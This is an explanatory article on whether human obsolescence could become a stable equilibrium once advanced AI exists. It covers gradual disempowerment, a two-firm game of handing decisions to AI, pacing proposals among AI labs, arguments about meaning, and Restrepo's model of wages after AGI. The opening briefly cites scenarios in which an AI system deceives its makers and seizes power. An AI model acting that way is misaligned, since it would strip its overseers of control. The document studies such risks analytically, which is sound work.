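# Human obsolescence as a long-run equilibrium of advanced AI

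## What it would mean for human obsolescence to be an equilibrium

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, human obsolescence is a state in which economic production, government decisions and culture no longer depend on human participation, though people may still be alive and comfortable. The idea is part of a wider discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people can do. Much of that discussion concerns sudden disasters, such as an AI system that deceives its makers and seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which firms, states and audiences replace people with AI one role at a time, and human influence declines without anyone taking it by force. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, raised the same worry in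 a newspaper. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises his concern that AI could quietly outcompete people in every part of society.

Some writers go further and treat obsolescence as a possible equilibrium, an outcome that lasts because nobody with the power to change it has a reason to. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced a May 2026 workshop in Berkeley, asks what the equilibrium looks like in a world "where humans are no longer necessary", and whether any equilibria preserve human values that do not help anyone compete. Answering these questions requires being careful about what "obsolescence" and "equilibrium" mean.

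### Necessity, authority and welfare

Unemployment is a much weaker condition than obsolescence. A person without a job may find another, and in the meantime still votes, buys things and owns things. Even an economy with no jobs at all could have human owners who tell the machines what to make. Obsolescence also doesn't require an AI takeover, an event in which AI systems gain power against the will of the people who held it. Nor does it imply extinction, since obsolete people might live well for centuries.

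In practice, people conflate these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who says that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something milder like gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz distinguishes several moments that a forecaster might have in mind, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome; the moment when AIs are visibly in charge; and the moment when everyone is dead. The point of no return is the closest of these to obsolescence, and a society could pass it without noticing.

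People could lose necessity, when the work gets done without them; authority, when their decisions no longer bind; or welfare, when their lives go badly. They can lose one of these and keep another. Enslaved plantation workers were necessary but had no authority. The passenger in a driverless taxi contributes nothing to the driving but still chooses the destination. A well-kept dog has welfare but neither necessity nor authority, and Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes OpenAI's chief executive rejecting that position for himself: "I don't want to be a Labrador." *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with a more resigned employee of a large AI lab, who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He does not prefer this outcome but thinks it much better than everyone dying.

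Obsolescence, as defined above, is the loss of both necessity and authority. If the instructions of owners or voters still determine what the machines do, human participation still makes a difference, however little work people do. Whether humans become obsolete therefore depends largely on whether they can keep authority once they are no longer needed. Ankit Mishra, in *Obsolescence without hostility*, frames the issue as whether human participation remains "causally significant" once AI outperforms people at the things that matter.

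The definition doesn't specify how well off people would be, and Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two cases. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may be richer than today, but control a shrinking share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy on paper.

### Five ideas that go by similar names

"Equilibrium" can mean different things. Game theorists usually mean a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an example, since a lone driver who switched to the left would risk a crash. Biologists have a related idea, evolutionary stability, which means that a small group of variants cannot spread through the population. In a forest of tall trees, for example, a few short ones get too little light and die out. Evolutionary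 stability can therefore hold without anyone choosing or reasoning.

A system is in a steady state when the quantities of interest stay constant, as the water level in a bath does when the tap fills it as fast as the drain empties it. An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves once it enters, and the standard example is the extinction of a species.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard for judging outcomes. An outcome meets it if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. If one child has the whole cake, the division is efficient, because any slice given to another child must be taken from the first.

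Showing that an outcome is an equilibrium does not show whether it is good. When everyone at a concert stands to see over the row in front, nobody sees better than if all had stayed seated, and everybody's legs hurt. Standing is still stable, because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Sitting would be more efficient, but it lasts only until a few people in the front row stand up and those behind them have to stand to see.

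It also doesn't settle how long the outcome will last. A Nash equilibrium lasts only as long as the payoffs behind it, and a new law can change those payoffs. Anyone who thinks obsolescence would be permanent has to show separately that it is an absorbing state.

### A game with two rivals

Suppose two rival firms each choose whether to keep people involved in their decisions or hand those decisions to AI. The AI decides faster and better, so if only one firm hands over its decisions, it takes business from the other. If both do, neither has an advantage, and both firms' owners have given up control they valued. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the owners, with the row firm's number first.

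| | Rival keeps people | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm hands over** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps people, the firm gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by handing over. If the rival hands over, the firm gets 1 by keeping people and 2 by handing over. Handing over is better by 1 in either case, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Both firms therefore hand over and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both kept people. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

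The same payoffs also apply to a population. Suppose many firms meet at random and one in ten keeps people in charge. The human-run firms average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the others average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. If the more successful kind of firm grows, the human-run kind shrinks, whatever its managers believe. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument when they predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut human involvement will eventually lose their places to those who do not. But this result assumes that firms meet at random. A small group of human-run firms that dealt with one another more than half the time would outperform the rest, because each earns 3 when it deals with another human-run firm.

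A regulator can change this result by imposing a penalty *p* on any firm that hands over. Handing over then brings 4 − *p* or 2 − *p*, depending on what the other firm does, while keeping people still brings 3 or 1. Because the advantage of handing over was exactly 1 in both cases, any penalty above 1 makes keeping people the dominant choice. With *p* = 1.5, for instance, the firm compares 2.5 with 3 and 0.5 with 1, and keeps its people both times. With a penalty below 1, both firms still hand over and receive lower payoffs than they would without the penalty.

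Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, so a regulator who catches one offender in four needs a fine above 4. Coverage matters just as much. If the penalty of 1.5 applies to one firm but not to its foreign rival, the firm it covers keeps people and gets 1, its worst possible payoff, while the rival hands over to AI and gets 4.

The dilemma depends entirely on the order of the payoffs. If handing over alone brought only 2.5, perhaps because customers dislike firms with nobody in charge, then "both keep people" would also be a Nash equilibrium, and each firm's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. If both handing over brought 3.5 each, the owners would face no dilemma. They would both gladly choose obsolescence, and any loss would fall on employees and citizens, who make no choices in the game. The firms also play the game only once, whereas rivals who meet repeatedly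 can reward and punish each other.

### Whether anyone is playing this game

*The Silent Consensus* states most clearly that firms face such payoffs. OpenAI published the essay as the view of its author, Dean Ball, and not the company's. Ball imagines a company, of a kind that does not exist yet, whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor, even one who uses AI for help. If people only slow such a business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel".

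AI developers are a partial real example. They are choosing how fast to build AI rather than how much to let it decide, but the two choices have a similar structure. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They want shared safety standards so that the more cautious company does not fall behind, in effect asking for a change in the payoffs.

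Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorts the remedies by who has to agree to them. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and committed the company to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Common limits on the rate of progress require agreement from the other companies in democratic countries, and some forms of that coordination need government support for legal reasons. A worldwide limit requires China's agreement. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. We would expect this from the game, since restraint puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals don't share it.

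The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but the governments did not, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Washington has since moved partway toward the proposal. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a White House accord now advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators. Amodei also outlines legislation with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This legislation would be a penalty in the game's sense if it were passed and enforced.

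The game doesn't fit these cases perfectly. No firm in the game restrains itself alone, yet OpenAI paused and Anthropic let the evaluators in. Either these companies care about more than their competitive position or they gain something from restraint. Amodei believes they gain from it and describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose the company with the better safety practice and its competitors then copy the practice. In the game, a reward above 1 for keeping people would have the same effect as a penalty above 1 for handing over. Amodei cites Anthropic's own hiring experience as evidence, but grants that the race to the bottom is "very real". Some people in the industry seem to feel caught in the dilemma. In Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Teslo says that some of those who build AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop themselves.

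### Three senses of "rational"

Whether obsolescence would be a rational outcome depends on what "rational" means. It may mean that each party makes its best choice, given what the others do. It may mean that the parties would choose the outcome together if they could make a binding agreement. Or it may mean that an observer has good reason to expect the outcome.

In the two-firm game, handing over is rational for each firm, but the firms would jointly reject the result. Ball warns of exactly this kind of case, in which wise decisions at every step add up to an outcome that nobody favours. Conflating these senses makes obsolescence look like something humanity has in effect agreed to, merely because each step towards it made sense to whoever took it.

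A person can consistently expect human disempowerment without wanting it, as the lab employee in Teslo's essay does. But showing that handing over is the dominant strategy in a two-by-two game gives no reason to predict it in the world unless the real payoffs have the same order and nothing outside the game intervenes.

### What the claim assumes

For obsolescence to be an equilibrium, and a lasting one, at least five things have to be true.

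1. AI is better than people at everything that matters to production, government and culture. Being better at most things is not enough, since people would remain necessary for the rest.
2. AI is cheap enough to use. A machine can outperform a person at some task and still leave it to the person, if the machine's time is worth more elsewhere.
3. Rivalry punishes restraint. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to suffer a serious disadvantage, possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. A monopolist, or a state with no serious rivals, would feel much less of this.
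4. No authority can impose binding limits on all the rivals at once. This is the assumption that a penalty above 1 removes.
5. There is no way back. If people could later reclaim the roles they gave up, the state would not be absorbing, and even a small yearly chance of return would add up over a long enough period.

Each of these assumptions supports a different part of the claim. Better and cheaper AI would be enough to make people unnecessary, at least in ordinary production. Rivalry and the lack of enforcement are needed to explain why people would also give up authority they would rather keep. The claim that this would be permanent depends on the last assumption, which nothing in the one-shot game supports. An objector can therefore challenge the argument at several points, and a defender who has shown only that AI will surpass people at every task still has to establish most of it.

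### Where AI stands in December 2026

The assumption about ability is the easiest to check against present evidence, and AI does not yet satisfy it, though it is very advanced in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

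AI is also speeding up its own development. METR, an outside evaluation group with unusual access to Anthropic, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures and a finding that matters more for obsolescence, that human researchers remain in control of the process. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training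 on its own. Outsiders cannot fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On messy real tasks, the systems can complete only far shorter jobs than benchmark trends suggest, and at OpenAI the length of those jobs grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

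Forecasts of full automation differ by more than a decade, even among people who follow the same evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had estimated that this was at least most of a decade away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to think they could automate all white-collar work.

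Two weeks after the first of these essays, Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Much of the disagreement over timing is about whether AI systems can improve themselves many times over on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such self-improvement produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even Erdil's date has moved closer. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pressed him on why the full automation of remote work alone should take another 30 years.

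*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from Kokotajlo's group, is at the short end of the forecasts. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is at the long end. It argues that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades, because methods, applications and adoption each advance at their own speed. Neither forecast gives a date for obsolescence. An AI that could do every job might exist for years before firms and governments reorganised around it, and even then people might still be giving it orders.

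## The argument that successful optimization makes people unnecessary

Forecasts of when AI could do every job leave open what would happen to people afterwards. Ankit Mishra addresses this question in *Obsolescence without hostility*, published in *AI & Society* in March 2026. The argument is conditional, concerns the long run and doesn't depend on dates. In it, people become unnecessary because AI succeeds at what they built it to do, without anyone being attacked or coerced.

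Set out as steps, the argument in the paper's abstract is this:

1. The limits that still keep AI from surpassing people are mainly technological and economic. No principle stands in the way.
2. If those limits fall, AI comes to outperform people in production, coordination, governance and creative problem-solving, and no longer requires their involvement.
3. Human action then stops shaping collective outcomes.
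4. Optimization, the search for whatever scores best against some goal, makes things converge. Weaker ways of doing things lose out without anyone forbidding them, and functional differences dissolve.
5. Human meaning has historically rested on being needed, so its foundations weaken once people are not.
6. Under these conditions, human obsolescence is a "rationally plausible long-horizon equilibrium".

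Ankit Mishra calls this outcome "extinction by success". "Extinction" is a metaphor here, since the people concerned may all be alive.

### Surpassing people

Even if no law of physics or logic prevents AI from surpassing people, economic limits can last a long time. An economic limit could disappear, but that doesn't mean it will. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound until 2003, and no airline has done so since, largely because of the cost.

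Some roles are open only to humans. Computers have long beaten the best human chess players, but a computer cannot become the human champion. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher John Danaher points out that human tournaments remain popular and competitive. He doubts that people could become obsolete at everything, since they keep finding new purposes and value some activities, such as games and friendships, for their own sake. But he accepts that they can become obsolete at particular skills. The human "computers" who once did arithmetic for scientific and military research were as good at it as ever when digital machines replaced them.

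People could go on playing in chess tournaments while machines decided everything else, including how a country uses its land and money. But elections decide those things, and only people can make up a human electorate. A machine might predict the voters' choice, or make a wiser one, without having voted, so its superior performance alone is no reason to stop holding elections.

It is also unclear what it would mean for machines to outperform people at governing. Factory owners can measure success in cost per tonne, but two citizens who disagree about how much liberty to trade for safety may disagree about whether a machine governs well, even if they agree on every fact about what it does. Danaher defines obsolescence relative to goals and standards set by economic, political, social and personal forces. If people still set the standard for government, they still influence how the machines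 govern.

### Unnecessary and powerless

The argument is weakest when it moves from the claim that AI no longer requires people to the claim that people no longer shape what happens. Suppose that a collective outcome *Y* depends on the work people do, *L*, and the directions they give, *D*, so that *Y* = *F*(*L*, *D*). Better machines could make *Y* the same however much people worked, but *Y* might still depend on *D*.

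If machines did all the building in a town, the residents could still decide what gets built. Suppose they vote by 501 to 499 for a hospital over a stadium, and the machines build the hospital. If two of the majority had voted the other way, the machines would have built the stadium. Some people already influence decisions without contributing labour. Pensioners vote without doing paid work, and shareholders can help to remove a company's directors without ever having worked there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between human labour and human values.

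Ankit Mishra could reply that governance is already on the list of things AI does without human involvement. But if this means that AI does the administrative work of government, such as drafting laws and processing claims, voters could still direct it, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that AI also decides what government is for, and people have no say, the conclusion follows only because the premise already contains it.

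The argument is incomplete without a reason why people who hold authority would give it up or lose it. Rivalry might be one, as in the game between two firms, where owners hand over decisions they would rather keep. But that would be a further premise, and it would have to hold for voters and governments as well as firms.

### Whether optimization makes everything alike

Ankit Mishra treats uniformity as the central mechanism. The idea is clearly right in the simplest case. If every bakery wants to make the cheapest possible loaf, and there is one cheapest way to make it, competition will lead all the surviving bakeries to that method without anyone ordering them to adopt it.

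Things are different when there is more than one best answer. Suppose a design has a single adjustable feature, *x*, and its performance is −(*x*² − 1)². Performance reaches its maximum of 0 at both *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, and dips to −1 halfway between them. A designer who starts at 0.2 and makes small improvements will end up at 1, while one who starts at −0.2 will end up at −1. The two designs are equally good, so neither designer has a reason to change. A more powerful optimizer could compare both peaks, so if one were even slightly higher, it might move every design there. Better optimization can therefore remove some variety, but it leaves differences between equally good options, and between options where switching loses more than it gains.

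Specialisation can also keep firms different. Suppose ten firms serve 100 customers. Sixty customers want cheap goods, 40 want durable ones, and each group divides evenly among the firms selling what it wants. If six firms make cheap goods and four make durable ones, each firm has ten customers. A firm that switched to cheap goods would be one of seven sharing 60 customers and would get about 8.6, while a firm that switched to durable goods would be one of five sharing 40 and would get 8. No firm gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which firms differ.

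Optimizers with different goals don't need to converge either. A town that wants quiet and a town that wants growth could use the same AI planner and end up looking nothing alike. But over a long enough period, selection might act on the goals themselves. Suppose two communities start out equally wealthy, and one grows at 3% a year while the other, which saves less and enjoys more, grows at 2%. After 500 years, the faster one has about 99% of their combined wealth. The slower one is nearly 20,000 times richer than when it began, so it is disempowered relative to the faster one but not in absolute terms. This example assumes that both growth rates last for five centuries and that the faster community never takes anything from the slower.

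Uniformity doesn't determine whether people become obsolete or keep their authority. Despite their variety, all ten firms in the example could be entirely automated, with different machines serving each group of customers. Conversely, every office in the world could run the same AI, with each copy still following its owner's instructions.

On a more charitable reading, the differences that dissolve are those between people and machines. People once had roles because they could do things that machines couldn't, and AI removes that advantage one function at a time. This reasonably describes automation, but it repeats the premise that AI will outperform people and adds no separate mechanism that would make the result last.

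### How much a "plausible equilibrium" commits to

The abstract describes a direction of change and an end state, but no players, payoffs or rules for how one state leads to the next. Without these, "equilibrium" is closer to a metaphor for where things settle. Evolutionary stability fits better than Nash equilibrium because Ankit Mishra's argument relies on selection. To establish that stability, one would have to show that a few communities that kept people in charge could not spread.

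One rich city might insist on human managers, judges and playwrights in a world that otherwise does without them. If its rivals ruin it, obsolescence is stable. If they leave it alone, the long-run outcome is a mixture, and if they copy it, obsolescence is unstable. Which outcome occurs depends on how much the city loses by keeping people in these jobs, whether it has to compete for land and energy, and who can protect it. We cannot infer any of these from the claim that AI performs better.

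Danaher comes closer to identifying the players. He argues that companies have reason to automate because it gives them an advantage over rivals, and that communities and governments do too, partly because they associate automation with growth. He infers that regulation from above is not always a credible remedy, since the regulators are part of the problem. This complicates the two-firm game, in which an outside regulator could end the dilemma with a large enough penalty. A government that fears falling behind its neighbours has its own dilemma. However, Danaher does not specify payoffs, and competing governments can still agree on limits. Explicit models come from economists such as Pascual Restrepo, who studies the value of human work under AGI, and Ely and Szentes, who study selection among machines.

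"Rationally plausible" is also a modest phrase, since it means only that an observer could reasonably take the outcome seriously. Incompatible outcomes can both be plausible in this sense, just as a win by either candidate is plausible before a close election.

Plausibility also falls quickly over a chain of steps. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance to each of four steps, given the ones before it: AI surpasses people in all the relevant domains, people become unnecessary, they lose authority, and the result lasts. The chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With 60% at each step, it is about 13%. Someone could call either figure plausible, so the conclusion is compatible with obsolescence being unlikely.

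### Meaning without being needed

Much of the paper is about what obsolescence would do to the meaning of people's lives. In Ankit Mishra's account, scarcity forced people to help produce what they needed, which gave them social roles, and those roles brought recognition and purpose. A village respects its baker partly because it needs bread. Mishra thinks the existentialist answer, that individuals find meaning in what they make of their own lives, cannot work for a whole society whose members' actions change nothing. On this view, meaning requires a future that is still open and that people's own actions help to settle.

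The history may be accurate, but it shows only that necessity has been a source of meaning, and other sources may exist. The outcome of a chess game is uncertain and depends entirely on the players, even though nobody else needs them to play. But the game has no consequences for other people, and the dispute is largely about how much that matters.

Danaher thinks people could do without such consequences. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that goods and virtues belong to particular practices, so a person can be a good baker or a good dancer but not good in general. People could then live well by pursuing activities worth doing for their own sake, provided their culture stopped valuing people mainly for what they contribute. Danaher sees this as a liberation, and quotes the eighteenth-century writer Madame de Lambert on how old age frees women from the tyranny of other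 people's opinions. His hardest example is Albert, who trains as a surgeon for twenty years and is surpassed by a robot just as he finishes. Danaher accepts that this is bad for Albert, but suspects Albert might have wanted something else if he had grown up in a culture that attached less importance to careers.

Evidence about present-day work doesn't settle whether meaning depends on being needed. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind reviews the theoretical and empirical research and finds the link between work and meaning far less clear than people commonly suppose. It varies from one worker to another and has changed over time. This makes it harder to argue that meaning depends on being needed in general, but people can be needed without doing paid work, as a parent is when comforting a child.

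In a narrower debate about achievement, Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation creates "achievement gaps", in which a workplace produces something valuable but its workers contribute too little to count it as their own achievement. They presented these as the counterpart of responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard (2021) agrees that automation threatens achievement at work and that policy should respond, but denies that the problem is a gap in responsibility.

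Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that Knell and Rüther extended the worry from the value of work's results to the process of working, where they hold that AI could also create "striving gaps". But in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, they conclude that a life without wage work could still be meaningful enough, though it would lose some sources of meaning.

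Scripter is less optimistic, arguing that the existence of hobbies doesn't compensate someone who has lost a career, because people build up meaning over years, through particular projects and in a society organised around jobs. But he is writing about the transition, when many people have lost their work and many others still have it. He grants that people could conceivably lead meaningful lives outside today's world of work, and he notes Nick Bostrom's point that these harms may not arise in a world where nobody has worked for a long time. His argument is therefore a strong reason to expect a painful transition but a much weaker one to expect permanent meaninglessness.

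One argument in this literature does support Ankit Mishra. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (2025), Cordasco and Véliz argue that holding back the technology that would replace workers wouldn't protect their self-esteem, because the workers would realise that they owed their role to the policy and not to anyone's need for them. If so, a government could preserve jobs without preserving the feeling of being needed. But Cordasco and Véliz do not think self-esteem has to come from being indispensable, and they suggest play, or the pursuit of excellence in collaboration with machines, as alternatives.

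Whoever is right about meaning, the stability of obsolescence depends on what people want and whether they have the power to get it. In the game between two firms, owners who think human involvement gives life meaning will keep people if doing so is worth more than 1 to them, even if their theory of meaning is false. The unhappiness of employees and citizens doesn't affect the outcome, because they are not players.

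Danaher's optimism might make obsolescence more stable, since people who are content without being needed have less reason to resist it. If Ankit Mishra is right, people would have a strong reason to want their old roles back, but they could act on it only if their votes or property still gave them control over the machines after they lost their work.

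## How human work loses its economic weight

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines how much human work would be worth after AGI, using an explicit economic model. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. The model has two premises: AI developers eventually learn to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute, and the stock of compute grows without limit.

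### People and compute as substitutes

For each kind of work, labelled ω, the amount the economy completes is

*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω).

Here *L*(ω) is the work people do, *Q*(ω) is the compute assigned to the task, and α(ω) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 4 for repairs, then 4 units of compute add as much as one unit of a repairer's work. Until somebody works out how to automate a task, its α is infinite. AGI means that every α is finite, though some may still be so high that automating the task would waste compute.

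Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot do without bottleneck work as it grows. Output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level, and its price can stay bounded, while the rest of the economy expands. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics as examples.

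### Why machines take over every bottleneck

Suppose an economy needs only repairs and accounts, and its output is the square root of their product. It has one repairer and one accountant, neither of whom can do the other's job. Without machines, each completes one unit of work, so output is 1. In a competitive economy, workers earn what their work adds at the margin, which here is 0.5 each.

If machines are added that need 4 units of compute for a repair and 1 for a set of accounts, they do only accounts at first. As the number of accounts grows, another set adds less to output and another repair adds more. Once there are more than four sets of accounts for every repair, using 4 units of compute for one repair adds more to output than using them for four more sets of accounts, so the machines start doing both.

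Restrepo points out that this is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that two trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, because the principle does not require both partners to specialise fully. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. Machines are in the position of the large country, so they would do repairs as well as keep accounts. If they left a bottleneck task to a fixed number of people, growth would stall.

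### Why wages follow the cost of compute

With plenty of compute, the best plan is to split it equally between the two tasks. Eight units then produce one repair and four sets of accounts, which gives an output of 2, so each unit of compute is worth 0.25. The repairer saves 4 units of compute and so earns 1, while the accountant saves 1 unit and earns 0.25. No employer will pay either of them more, because compute would do the same work for that price.

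In general the wage is *A*α, where *A* is the output that a unit of compute produces. Someone who can do several jobs ends up in the one that costs the most to replicate with machines. This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. If its wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace it, firms would automate it. They leave it to people only because enough people are available to keep the wage low.

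When all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes *Y* = *A*(*Q* + α*L*). Suppose *A* = 1 and it would take one unit of compute to replace everyone's work, so α*L* = 1.

| Compute (*Q*) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Wages do not fall in any row of this table. Human work saves the same amount of compute in each row, and workers' share of income shrinks only because the machines' output grows.

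How long this would take depends on how much compute is needed to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If replacing each of 8 billion people took as much compute as a brain, the world's stock would have to grow at least 80,000-fold. With annual doubling, that would take 16 to 23 years. The comparison is crude, since software doesn't have to imitate a brain to do somebody's job. But on any of these estimates, the human contribution is negligible next to Restrepo's long-run figure for compute, 10⁵⁴.

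Wages stay constant in the table because it holds technology fixed. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, which makes all work more productive, whether a person or a machine does it. People's wages could then keep rising even though their work made up very little of the economy. If technology improved tenfold in the last row of the table, output would rise to 1,000 and wages to 10, and the labour share would still be 1%.

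Other models separate wages from the labour share in a similar way. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative costs change. More AI reduces the labour share if this elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers receive a smaller share of a larger total income. The American labour share has already fallen, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official data in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). That paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise average wages.

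### Average wages and particular wages

In the repair economy, machines raised total wages from 1 to 1.25, even though they halved the accountant's pay. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI can never be lower than in an economy without such machines. In the proof, a representative 1% of workers leave for a zone without AI and work there as people did before. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, they produce 1% of what the old economy produced. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding, which equals their current wages. If they produced more than that in the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

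In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. One of their objections is that the proof compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers start from partial automation.

In the repair economy, suppose engineers have automated accounts but not repairs, and there are 99 units of compute. With 100 sets of accounts for every repair, the repairer earns 5 and the accountant 0.05. If someone then invents a repair robot that needs 4 units of compute, output rises from 10 to 26, but total wages fall from 5.05 to 1.25. Total wages are still above the original 1, as the proof implies, but the repairer's wage has fallen by four-fifths, to 1.

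In Restrepo's account of the transition, total wages climb smoothly if compute is scarce, because firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile. If compute is plentiful but firms lack the know-how, they automate each task as soon as they can, and its workers immediately lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable.

### Work that machines cannot do

The labour share goes to zero only if every α is finite. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops this assumption for some physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, takes far more computation than mathematics or logic. Bara models output as *Y* = *X*c¹⁻ᵝ*X*pᵝ, where *X*c is cognitive work and *X*p is physical work. If machines can never do some essential physical task, the labour share settles at β however much compute there is.

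To preserve labour's share of income in the long run, a task has to be impossible for machines, not just expensive. In Bara's numerical example, β is 0.5, compute grows by about 22% a year, and physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. Machines have enough compute for the cognitive work after about 11.5 years, which cuts the labour share from 100% to 50%. They have enough for the physical work after about 92 years, and the share falls to zero. The ten-million-fold difference in compute only delays that outcome by about 80 years.

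Bara presents this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's α already varies from task to task. The long-run result changes only because of the infinite cost. An economy with an essential task that no machine can do has not developed AGI in Restrepo's sense, so the objection amounts to saying that AGI may never fully arrive.

The constant labour share also depends on Bara's formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is exactly 1. The next table shows what happens at other elasticities. Only people can do physical work, which stays at 1, while machines raise cognitive work from 1 to 99. The two kinds of work have equal weight, and in each case output starts at 1, the wage at 0.5 and the labour share at 50%.

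| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 9.95 | 4.97 | 50% |
| 2 | 29.97 | 2.74 | 9% |

Wages rise in every row, but at an elasticity of 2 labour's share of income heads towards zero, even though the economy always needs one task that only people can do.

Some work may stay human because customers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. But Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He suggests that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best. That seems plausible for therapy and even more so for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but much less plausible for sport.

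If people always spent 5% of their income on things they wanted other people to provide, the labour share could not fall below 5%. Nobody knows what the figure would be in a much richer society. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) argues that total labour income near full automation depends on how fast the set of tasks that need people shrinks compared with how fast people's productivity in those tasks grows. Labour income can therefore stay above zero even as those tasks disappear.

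### Bottlenecks in software

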